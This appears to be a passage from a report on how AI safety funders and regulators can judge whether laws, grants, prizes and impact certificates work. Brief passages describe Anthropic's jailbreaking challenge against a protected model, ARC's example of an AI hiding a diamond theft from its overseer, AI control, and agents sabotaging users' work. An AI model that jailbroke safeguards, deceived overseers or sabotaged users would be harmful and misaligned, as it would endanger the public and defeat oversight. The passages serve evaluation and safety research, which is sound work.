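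State laws are harder to cancel, but the federal government has repeatedly tried to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to one. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) counts California's laws among the task force's targets. Tech Jack Solutions reported that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws. Congress was still deadlocked in August.

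Colorado's experience suggests how much such pressure can achieve. The state passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024 and later postponed its start date. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it. On 14 May the governor signed a much narrower replacement that starts in January 2027, so the original law never took effect. The original dealt with matters such as lending and housing, not catastrophes, but a court could block a frontier AI law in the same way.

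### A measured case in New York City

No frontier AI law is old enough for a good study of whether companies obey it. The closest law for which compliance has been measured is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers that use such tools have had to pay for a yearly independent audit of race and gender bias, post the results online and tell applicants about the software.

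For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask what they had missed. The results were:

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
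|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study doesn't show that. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
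- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It had an audit done but chose not to post it.
- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It posted the documents where the students couldn't find them.

The third reason is especially important, because the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and no outsider can check. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said it didn't apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where no one can tell from missing documents whether a company has broken the law.

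The true compliance rate could therefore be almost anything. If the law applied to 10% of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, or about 27, the 14 audits would mean roughly half had complied. If it applied to 60%, the rate would be 9%. The sample was also unusual, since most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates.

The audit results employers did publish may have been misleading. Auditors compare the rates at which the software selects each group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market would fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Local Law 144 doesn't ban biased tools, so an employer with a bad result could reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit for publishing it more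 than the city's fine for withholding it.

Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review in which the New York State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 problems in 32 companies' published audits. The city agency in charge had found one in the same documents. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. A funder that judged the law by the agency's own figures would have thought compliance was almost perfect.

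Frontier AI laws could produce the same confusion. If California's first yearly summary contains few incidents, developers may have had few, the definition may have excluded most of them, or companies may not have reported them. SB 53 has one advantage, because there are only a handful of large frontier developers and they are well known. But the companies still make the first judgment about what counts as an incident.

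### The case for weak first laws

The Cornell researchers nonetheless argue that Local Law 144 was doing some good. They think it is most likely to change the industry by making employers record what their tools do, discuss the results, and ask whether they need the tools at all. One company told them it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere, so its conduct changed, but some of the activity moved out of the law's reach. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers becoming cautious. Compliance may also have improved slowly. The Cornell researchers knew of 19 public audit reports a month after the law took effect, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 by November 2024, which is still a tiny number for a city of more than eight million people.

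In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for SB 53. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or act too late if they wait. A disclosure law can help by producing evidence for better laws. People also move between these institutions. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which needs such expertise, and others have gone to Coefficient Giving and Anthropic.

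Events in California after the Hugging Face hack fit this argument fairly well:

- On 21 August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. As The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recalls, the company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.
- On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.
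- By the end of September, California had enacted two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists among the session's most discussed bills.
- On 18 November, Newsom published an expert panel's recommendations on catastrophic risks. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, calls them "sweeping", and the Governor of California's announcement (2026) presents them as next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

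So far, though, little of this binds developers. Moses explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and that AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. The November recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January. A California bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of lawmakers agree that it is urgent.

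It is also unclear how much SB 53 contributed. Evidence from the hack itself alarmed lawmakers, and SB 53 didn't require anyone to disclose the hack. SB 53 did give legislators a specific gap to fix, and officials had to explain in public why the law didn't apply. That probably helped, but a dramatic enough accident might have led to new rules anyway.

A weak law can also take the place of a stronger one. When Mission Local asked whether vetoing SB 1047 had been a mistake, Newsom's office said the question ignored SB 53. A former OpenAI employee told the site that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years. Newsom warned in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security". That objection applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which requires less of developers.

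Whether a weak law is worth funding therefore depends on the alternative. SB 53 was better than no law, which is what California had after the veto of SB 1047, but it was a poor substitute for SB 1047 if a little more pressure could have saved that bill. People who thought SB 1047 was harmful would prefer SB 53.

The most direct evidence for weak first laws would be a regulator learning of a serious incident through a mandatory report, before the public knew, and then acting on it. The case would also be stronger if later laws cited data that the first one produced, or if officials who gained experience under it went on to enforce something stricter. Researchers could also compare places that began with weak laws with similar places that had none, and see which adopted strict laws first, but they would have to allow for how cautious each place's politicians already were. The American examples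 are mixed, since Illinois went further than the states before it and Colorado retreated.

### Better milestones than passage

A policy grant often ends when the governor signs the bill, just as the hardest part begins. A funder that wants to know whether the law is working needs milestones for the later steps, such as these invented ones:

| Step | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Survival | On 1 January 2029, Illinois still requires annual audits of large frontier developers, and no court has blocked the requirement |
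| Staff | By the end of 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services employs at least five people who have worked on testing AI models |
| Compliance | By the end of 2027, the office tells lawmakers that it has received every risk summary due from large developers |
| Information | By the end of 2028, the office confirms that a mandatory report was the first it had heard of at least one serious incident |
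| Changed conduct | By the end of 2029, an auditor finds a serious fault in a developer's safeguards, and a later audit confirms that the developer has fixed it |
| Conduct that matters | By the end of 2030, a developer delays or restricts a frontier model because a regulator or a legally required auditor objected |

The last milestone would be the best evidence of lower risk, but a developer that expects an objection may fix the problem beforehand, so that no delay occurs. The changed-conduct milestone can be met too easily, because an auditor who looks for trivial faults will always find some for the developer to fix. Scoring either milestone would therefore require someone with technical knowledge and access to the audits.

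A funder should also write down predictions about how the law might do harm, such as "20% chance that by 2029 a governor or committee chair cites this law as a reason to reject a stronger one". Other predictions could cover developers moving their riskiest work to where the law doesn't apply, or writing vaguer frameworks to avoid breaking them.

Checking all this would cost little compared with passing the law. The Midas Project based its complaint on a comparison of OpenAI's framework with what the company published about a new model, and the Cornell study relied on students working for extra credit. But someone has to be paid to keep checking after the campaign ends. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California, and most of them are probably working on the next bill.

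## Public reviews of past grants and organisations

AI safety funders seldom pay for this kind of checking on their own grants either. A retrospective review assesses, after a grant has ended, what it achieved compared with what the funder expected. Anyone making one has five decisions to take, and each can change the verdict:

- Which grants to review. A complete round or a random sample gives a success rate, while a list of favourites gives only examples.
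- What the funder expected. A written goal from before the grant is best, because people who know the result tend to misremember their predictions.
- What evidence to gather. A web search is cheap but misses unpublished work, and grantees who answer questions have a stake in the answers.
- Who judges. A funder's own staff know the most about a grant, and have the most reason to like it.
- What to publish. A summary protects the grantees, but readers can't check it.

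### Two early rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund

Sempere's 2021 review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, covered 23 grants worth $803,650 from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He skipped five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest.

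| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven grants did as well as expected or better. The six that left very little information held 36% of the money, so the success rate depends heavily on how one counts them:

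| Treatment of the six unclear grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 74% | 76% |
| Leave them out | 65% | 63% |
| Count them as failures | 48% | 41% |
| Count them and the five skipped grants as failures | 39% | 33% |

Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which he found intuitively disappointing, but he didn't explain the figure. It fits the last row, so he may have been counting all 28 grants, or he may just have been writing loosely. Either way, it is too harsh to count grants with little online as failures, because when he followed up on some of those grantees, he found that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

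The ratings compare each grant with its own aims, so they don't show how much good any of them did. Six grants beat expectations and six fell short, which suggests the fund managers' expectations were about right on average. One reader thought the results were too good for a fund that was supposed to take risks. Another pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99% of the benefit, and that this grant might be among those that fell short. A small sample can also miss the grants that matter most. If one grant in 50 is a huge success, a review of 23 has a 63% chance of including none.

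Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One was of the $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, whose videos on AI safety averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 in the two years after it. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, at roughly 7 cents a view. He added that the videos' value probably depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure. The other was of a $50,000 grant to a community centre for rationalists and effective altruists in Moscow. Its organiser told him the money had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, though he relied mostly on the organiser's account.

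He inferred the aims of each grant from the fund's published reasons, some of which were hard to test. EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) repeats the managers' case for an earlier grant to Ought, a nonprofit that tries out alignment ideas in practical applications. Part of the aim was to show what kind of organisation they were likely to fund, and announcing the grant was enough to achieve that.

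Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better than the others. This is useful for choosing whom to fund, but it makes the effect of the grants harder to judge, because somebody who was already making videos or doing research unpaid might have carried on without the grant. Sempere's ratings don't subtract what grantees would have done anyway.

### Funders' reviews of their own grants

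Manifund's 2025 review of its AI safety regrants is closer to a set of case studies. Richardson picked out three "awesome" grants, one of them to Timaeus. Because he chose them as successes, they can't be used to estimate how often the regrants succeeded.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, had been running on $35,000 a year when two of Manifund's regrantors gave it a total of $37,000 in 2023 and 2024. Its subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000, and it covered the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek well before most Western media noticed the company in January 2025. Those are good results for a newsletter, but Richardson doesn't point to a government decision that its reporting changed, and ChinaTalk's reputation was already growing before the grants.

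The third grant helped Gavin Leech update a survey of AI safety research. Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000, and got $9,000 from two regrantors and $17,000 from Open Philanthropy and other donors. The new edition came out in December 2024 and received about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous one. A planned "glossy" version for policymakers never appeared, and the spare money went towards the next edition. Richardson thought the outcome slightly worse than he had hoped, but would have approved the grant even if he had known the result. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less sure that the grant had been particularly good.

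Funders can also keep dated notes and add to them as they learn more. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for a $200,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to the founders of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Linchuan Zhang had recommended it mainly as an investment in three strong engineers, and had not counted on prediction markets themselves being valuable. By June 2023 Zhang thought the team was performing at or moderately above expectations, but had "grown more confused" about the grant's value, partly because donors had less to give by then, so spending $200,000 on Manifold meant giving up more elsewhere. Bergal (2023), the fund's chair at the time, named Manifold among the grants that had been "great" in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*.

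The fund raised its bar for funding at the end of 2022, and its managers estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met the new one. Those grants hadn't got any worse, so a reviewer should distinguish a project that failed from one that only looks expensive now that money is short.

### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game beyond the fund's own website (*Review of Past Grants*, 2024). The company had released only one game, a city simulator from 2020, which it had since abandoned. Nicolae argued that the money could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children, and reported finding many worse cases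 among the fund's grants, but described them only in general terms.

The manager who evaluated the application agreed that the grant was "bad in-retrospect" and would probably not make it again. The fund made it at the peak of a boom driven partly by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when good projects were extremely hard to find. The manager added that most early-stage ventures produce nothing, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of engineering time at market rates. The manager also said that donors who wanted analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's should not give to the fund.

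I̶t is true that one failed game is very weak evidence against a hits-based fund.

That defence works only if the fund can also point to successful grants, and in 2024 it had no public record that would let a donor weigh its successes against its failures. Nicolae's selection has the opposite weakness to Richardson's, but it can't give a success rate either, because it consists of a single bad grant.

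Another manager said that grantees sent progress reports every six months and that many grant agreements let the fund reclaim money if progress was unsatisfactory. The manager was nervous about using that power unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress beforehand, and believed the developer had put in the promised hours. The fund could have paid in stages, but the manager said that agreeing on criteria for each stage could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

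Even a finished game might have been hard to judge. *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One of the fund's managers knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety because of it, while another knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through it and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. The managers could have learned more from a survey question put to people in the field than from their own acquaintances.

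### Reviews of whole organisations

Reviewers of an organisation also have to choose when to judge it. In 2023, anonymous critics posted a long review of Redwood Research, arguing that it had achieved too little for its funding and that its leaders lacked research experience. Redwood later became known for AI control, which means using AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, and in 2026 it helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. The critics may have been right about Redwood's early research, but a funder who stopped supporting Redwood in 2023 would not have contributed to its later work.

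Giving What We Can advises donors and reviews funders. It gave the Long-Term Future Fund a top rating, partly because of the quality of the fund's applicants, and allocated half of its own Risks and Resilience Fund to it (*Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, 2023). The other fund it relied on for catastrophic risks was Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund.

Both are now closing. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so its replacement has a new name and has to build its own track record. Giving What We Can therefore can't transfer the old fund's rating to the new one. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators of catastrophic-risk projects for 2026, and that only one, which funds work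 on nuclear weapons, was available and ready for a review. The organisation hopes to review others in early 2027, but for now it recommends no AI safety fund, just as a great deal of new money may soon arrive.

### The grant to OpenAI

People can agree on nearly all the facts about a grant and still disagree about whether it helped. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed a broader partnership instead. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

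Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI had other sources of money, but a board member who visited about once a week could argue for alignment research and for studying future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing AI risk. It found planning ten years ahead very hard, and thought that working closely with a leading developer would help it respond to whatever happened.

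Open Philanthropy and OpenAI already had close ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before it was published. Given these ties, sceptics would have trusted only a verdict from an outside reviewer.

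Much has happened since:

- In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.
- Dario and Daniela Amodei left and, with several colleagues, founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board the same year.
- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and competition between AI developers became much more intense.
- In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Helen Toner, a board member who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, lost her seat.

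Open Philanthropy listed follow-up questions for its grant to OpenAI. One was whether OpenAI would still be among the few leading AI research groups. It is, so Open Philanthropy was right about the company's importance, but people who think OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would count its leading position against the grant. Another was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and outsiders still can't tell. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years, but it has not published a thorough review.

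Critics objected to the grant from the start. Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI was presenting short-term work on AI capabilities as a route to safe superintelligence, which drew attention and money away from groups working on the real problem. Later critics have worried more that OpenAI sped up the race to build powerful AI. In the grant's favour, Karnofsky has said that the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage. It would be a stretch to also credit the grant with the influential safety work OpenAI's researchers have done, or with the $250 million that OpenAI's foundation expects to give to AI safety in 2026, which is more than eight times the size of the grant.

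An invented example shows why the dispute is so hard to settle. Two observers agree that the money and endorsement increased OpenAI's overall effect on the world by 1%, and that the board seat lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.015 percentage points. They disagree only about OpenAI itself:

| Change in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points | Observer who thinks OpenAI lowers the risk | Observer who thinks OpenAI raises it |
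|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's overall effect | −1 | +2 |
| The grant's 1% share of that effect | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| The board seat | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| The whole grant | −0.025 | +0.005 |

If the board seat had lowered the risk by 0.03 points, both observers would approve of the grant. A review could therefore make progress by finding out what Karnofsky changed at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021, without first settling whether OpenAI has been good for the world. The events of 2023 are less helpful because Karnofsky had left two years earlier, and because they might mean either that the board had real power to act on its worries or that it lost that power as soon as it used it.

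### GiveWell's lookbacks

Reviewers can learn much more when trials have already tested the last link in the chain. GiveWell began systematic "lookbacks" at individual grants in 2025, usually two to three years after making them. It started with grants that were large or important, and old enough to have results that could inform its next decisions. The table combines two cases from GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* with one from GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026):

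| Programme | Original estimate | Later estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for parents in Nigeria who vaccinate their children | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | It cost about $20 per child, not $40 |
| Vitamin A supplements in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | Fewer children were deficient, and more would have had supplements anyway |
| Chlorine dispensers at water points | About half of people use them | About a sixth | Perhaps the habit is hard to keep up |

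GiveWell found the error in the dispenser estimate through a study in Kenya that it had funded for other reasons. The charity running the programme had measured how many people used the chlorine, and GiveWell had checked the charity's written procedure. The study found much lower use in some of the same areas. GiveWell then paid an outside group to repeat the measurements, and concluded that most of the gap between the charity's figures and the independent ones came from departures from the written procedure, perhaps in choosing which households to visit or in reading the chlorine tests. Small errors of this kind multiply, so four that each inflate a figure by 30% will nearly triple it.

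GiveWell makes mistakes in its reviews as well. Twelve days after publishing the first two, it found that it had badly underestimated the vaccination programme. It raised its estimate of deaths averted from about 27,000 to about 45,000 for all $120 million it had given, and published an explanation.

These are still estimates. GiveWell did not run a new trial to count deaths, and it relied on an older trial for the effect of the vaccination payments. But by combining that trial with other evidence on vaccines and deaths, it can convert cheaper vaccinations into an estimate of lives saved. Nobody can do the same with ChinaTalk's subscribers or Miles's viewers. AI safety funders can still copy the second, independent measurement. For instance, if a grantee reports that three developers use its safety test, a reviewer can ask the developers whether they do.

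### Why so few reviews appear

Donors would find more public reviews useful. In the Future Matters survey, 13 of 22 major donors couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The sample is small, so the true share among similar donors could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, but even 40% is high for people giving away large sums.

Reviewers sometimes withhold their verdicts, in part because publishing them can harm individuals. Sempere kept his full review private because a researcher who had taken a sensible risk and failed might feel worse, or others might treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake would hurt the person it was about. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful.

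Other grants are confidential. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced in *July 2021* that public reports on the fund's grantees had become optional. The fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked it not to report on theirs. Bergal thinks the change attracted better applicants, but it also means a reviewer using the public list may see an unrepresentative part of the portfolio.

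Lack of staff time was probably the biggest obstacle to public reviews at the Long-Term Future Fund. Its part-time managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, while the number of grants it made each year rose almost eightfold between 2020 and early 2023. Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports because she thought making more good grants was more valuable than explaining past ones. That choice is reasonable in any single month, but a fund that keeps making it for several years may not know which of its grants were good. The fund commissioned some retrospective work, but one of its managers said in 2024 that they had been unhappy with the results.

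A reader of Nicolae's post suggested spending 2% of grant money on outside evaluation, and thought $60,000 would pay a competent person to review about three years of grants. According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Sempere's review covered less than 3% of those grants. Two per cent of $35 million is about $700,000, enough for 11 reviews at $60,000 each.

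The people best able to judge AI safety work also tend to depend on its funders or to be friends with the grantees. Redwood's critics stayed anonymous. One manager left the Long-Term Future Fund and did not return, partly out of scepticism about a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. After Sempere's review, the head of EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any review that readers rated highly enough, regardless of its conclusions, but worried that reviewers might still write what the fund wanted to hear.

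Grantees have even less reason to publicise failure. *What I didn't expect about being a funder* describes nonprofits that keep going as long as they can tell donors a compelling story. The Maternal Health Initiative is a rare exception. Its founders closed it after concluding that it had failed to achieve its goals. They had spent most of two years persuading donors and overworked nurses to support it.

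The Transformative AI Fund, which succeeded the Long-Term Future Fund, plans to publish quarterly reports that assess its impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. It has asked donors to judge it by these reports. The fund expects most of its grants to return little or nothing, so accurate reports should include many failures. It could collect these with little effort by automatically sending each grantee their original application, asking how well they met its goals, and having somebody audit a random sample of the answers, as a reader proposed in the video-game discussion. The fund could then publish the totals without embarrassing anyone, as Sempere did when he rated 23 grants and named only two of the recipients.

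## Prizes, retroactive funding and impact certificates

The Long-Term Future Fund paid $100,000 for a video game that never appeared. A funder can avoid this by waiting to see the work before paying for it. There are three main ways to do so:

- **Prize:** the funder announces a problem and a reward, then pays whoever solves it best.
- **Retroactive funding:** the funder looks at work that people have already done and pays what it judges the work to be worth. The blockchain project Optimism rewards useful software this way.
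- **Impact certificate:** a project sells shares in the credit for its results. Investors buy them at the start, which pays for the work, and hope that a funder will buy them later at a higher price.

With prizes, retroactive funding and impact certificates, someone other than the funder bears the risk that the work fails. Entrants bear it in a prize contest, as do people who start work hoping for retroactive payment. Investors bear it with certificates.

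### Prizes for AI safety

A prize suits a problem whose solution is hard to find but easy to recognise. Four AI safety prizes show how much this varies:

| Prize | Task | Entries | Money paid | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge (Alignment Research Center, 2022) | Propose a way to train an AI to report what it knows | 197 proposals | $274,000 | Some new ideas, but no solution |
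| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | Find an important task that larger language models do worse | Over 90 tasks | Eleven prizes of $5,000 | For seven of the eleven, the pattern did not hold in a much larger model |
| Jailbreaking challenge (Anthropic, February 2025) | Get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons | 339 people | $55,000 to four winners | Anthropic launched a later version of the protection that May |
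| SafeBench (Center for AI Safety, 2025) | Build a benchmark that helps measure or reduce AI risks | Nearly 100 benchmarks | $250,000 to eight winners | Government testers had already used at least one winner |

Anthropic's challenge was the easiest to judge, because the model either answered the questions or didn't. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all eight questions, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a single method. One of the four winners found such a method, so Anthropic learned about the weakness before relying on the classifiers to protect a more capable model.

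The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, set a much harder problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and has learned to predict what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and hangs a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report the theft instead of telling the person that the diamond is still there.

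ARC's prize competition offered $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal. The judges tested each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a way for an AI to do well in training and still give misleading answers. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC's researchers, but most explored approaches the researchers had already considered.

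The contest was still cheap. If each proposal took a week, ARC got almost four years of work for $274,000. But 72% of the proposals earned nothing, and people who need a salary can't do much work when pay is that uncertain. This matters more for a contest like SafeBench. A good benchmark can take a team several months and the top prize was $50,000, so most serious entrants would have needed other funding.

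Cybench, a hacking benchmark, won one of SafeBench's three top prizes. Coefficient Giving had helped pay for it, and government testers were already using it. The judges evidently recognised useful work, but the prize probably did little to produce it. The prize may still have encouraged other teams to build benchmarks.

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize could have paid out $250,000, but thought no entry deserved one of the larger prizes. A funder that makes only grants can rarely keep its money when the results disappoint. The organisers' decision looks wise in hindsight, since Google researchers soon tested a larger model and found that performance still worsened with model size on only four of the eleven winning tasks.

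### How a certificate works

Impact certificates are meant to give prize entrants the money they lack at the start. In a hypothetical example, a group needs $40,000 to build a tool that catches AI agents sabotaging their users' work. A large funder would value a working tool at $200,000 but gives the project only a 20% chance of success. The project's expected value to the funder is therefore $40,000, the same as its cost, and the funder has better uses for the money. An investor who knows the team puts the chance of success at 40%.

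1. The group values its certificate at $50,000. It sells 80% of the shares to the investor for $40,000 and keeps the rest.
2. The group spends the $40,000 trying to build the tool.
3. Two years later, if the tool works, the funder may buy the whole certificate for $200,000. The investor receives $160,000 and the group $40,000.
4. If the tool fails, or the funder has lost interest, the shares are worthless.

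The investor's expected return is:

(chance of success × chance that the funder then buys × payment for the shares) / cost of the shares − 1

It depends heavily on both chances:

| Chance of success | Chance that the funder buys a successful project | Chance of a payout | Average payment | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 30% | $48,000 | +20% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | $32,000 | −20% |
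| 20%, the funder's own estimate | 75% | 15% | $24,000 | −40% |

Even in the first row, the investor loses everything seven times out of ten. The expected profit of 20% over two years is about 9.5% a year, which is low for such a risky investment. In the third row, an investor who shares the funder's opinion should not invest. Certificates therefore appeal to people who think they know something the funder doesn't, and reward them if they are right.

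The funder pays for this knowledge. If the investor's estimate of a 40% chance of success is correct, direct grants of $40,000 would have bought successes at an average of $100,000 each, half the price of the certificate. A critic raised this problem when Manifund launched a certificate market in 2024. If a project costs $1 and is worth $10 to a funder, a grant leaves the funder with $9 of extra value, but a certificate can give that $9 to the investor. The funder can limit this loss by first making grants to the obviously good projects and leaving the rest to investors.

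### From a proposal to a market

In *Certificates of impact*, Christiano (2014) proposed that anyone who did some good could issue a certificate for it just by making a public statement, and that philanthropists would then try to collect certificates for as much good as possible. He acknowledged that judging a certificate's value is just as subjective as judging the value of the work. Christiano and Grace then offered to buy certificates themselves, in *$10k of experimental EA funding*.

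Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, organised the first full impact market in 2023 with the prediction site Manifold Markets, and Manifund grew out of the project. They promised to spend at least $20,000 on forecasting projects that turned out well. An anonymous donor's offer raised the possible total to $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update*. Investors funded 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued each one, and the organisers used the median.

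Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that investors had put in $33,220 and that the organisers spent about $31,000. Only three projects made a profit for their investors, and two of those did so because the organisers chose to pay more than the median. These are the three, with one that made a loss:

| Project | Invested | Paid to those investors |
|---|---|---|
| Classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
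| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| A study of how well people forecast long-term effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The $31,000 includes $2,024 for a founder of OPTIC and $2,300 for Manifolio's creator, both of whom had kept some shares. Investors as a group therefore got back at most 81 cents per dollar. The teacher of the Maryland classes had sold all his shares for $300, so his investor received the whole $7,500.

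Alexander rated the trial four out of ten, while Manifund gave it seven. Projects got funding and nobody exploited the rules, but Alexander disagreed with many of the investors' choices. Their biggest investment, $8,000, subsidised bets on the prediction site Polymarket, and the judges thought the subsidy added little. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, replied in the Astral Codex Ten discussion that a relative of the project's founder had supplied $7,400 of that money, so it was weak evidence of how outside investors choose.

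Manifund's next attempts went worse. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays about the future of AI, and Manifund invited writers to sell shares in their possible winnings. In Alexander's example, if a writer thinks an essay has a 10% chance of winning the $50,000 first prize and a buyer thinks it has a 20% chance, both should be happy with a price of $7,500. Writers offered shares in only five essays, and none won. The idea also had a basic flaw, because the writers had finished their work before anyone could invest in it.

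Manifund tried monthly evaluations for its Manifold Community Fund, which paid $16,000 to 12 projects. The judges' comments were useful, but nobody accepted an offer until the final round, because each offer covered only the work done so far. The judges also lost interest, and the last evaluation came a month late. The best projects had raised no money from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

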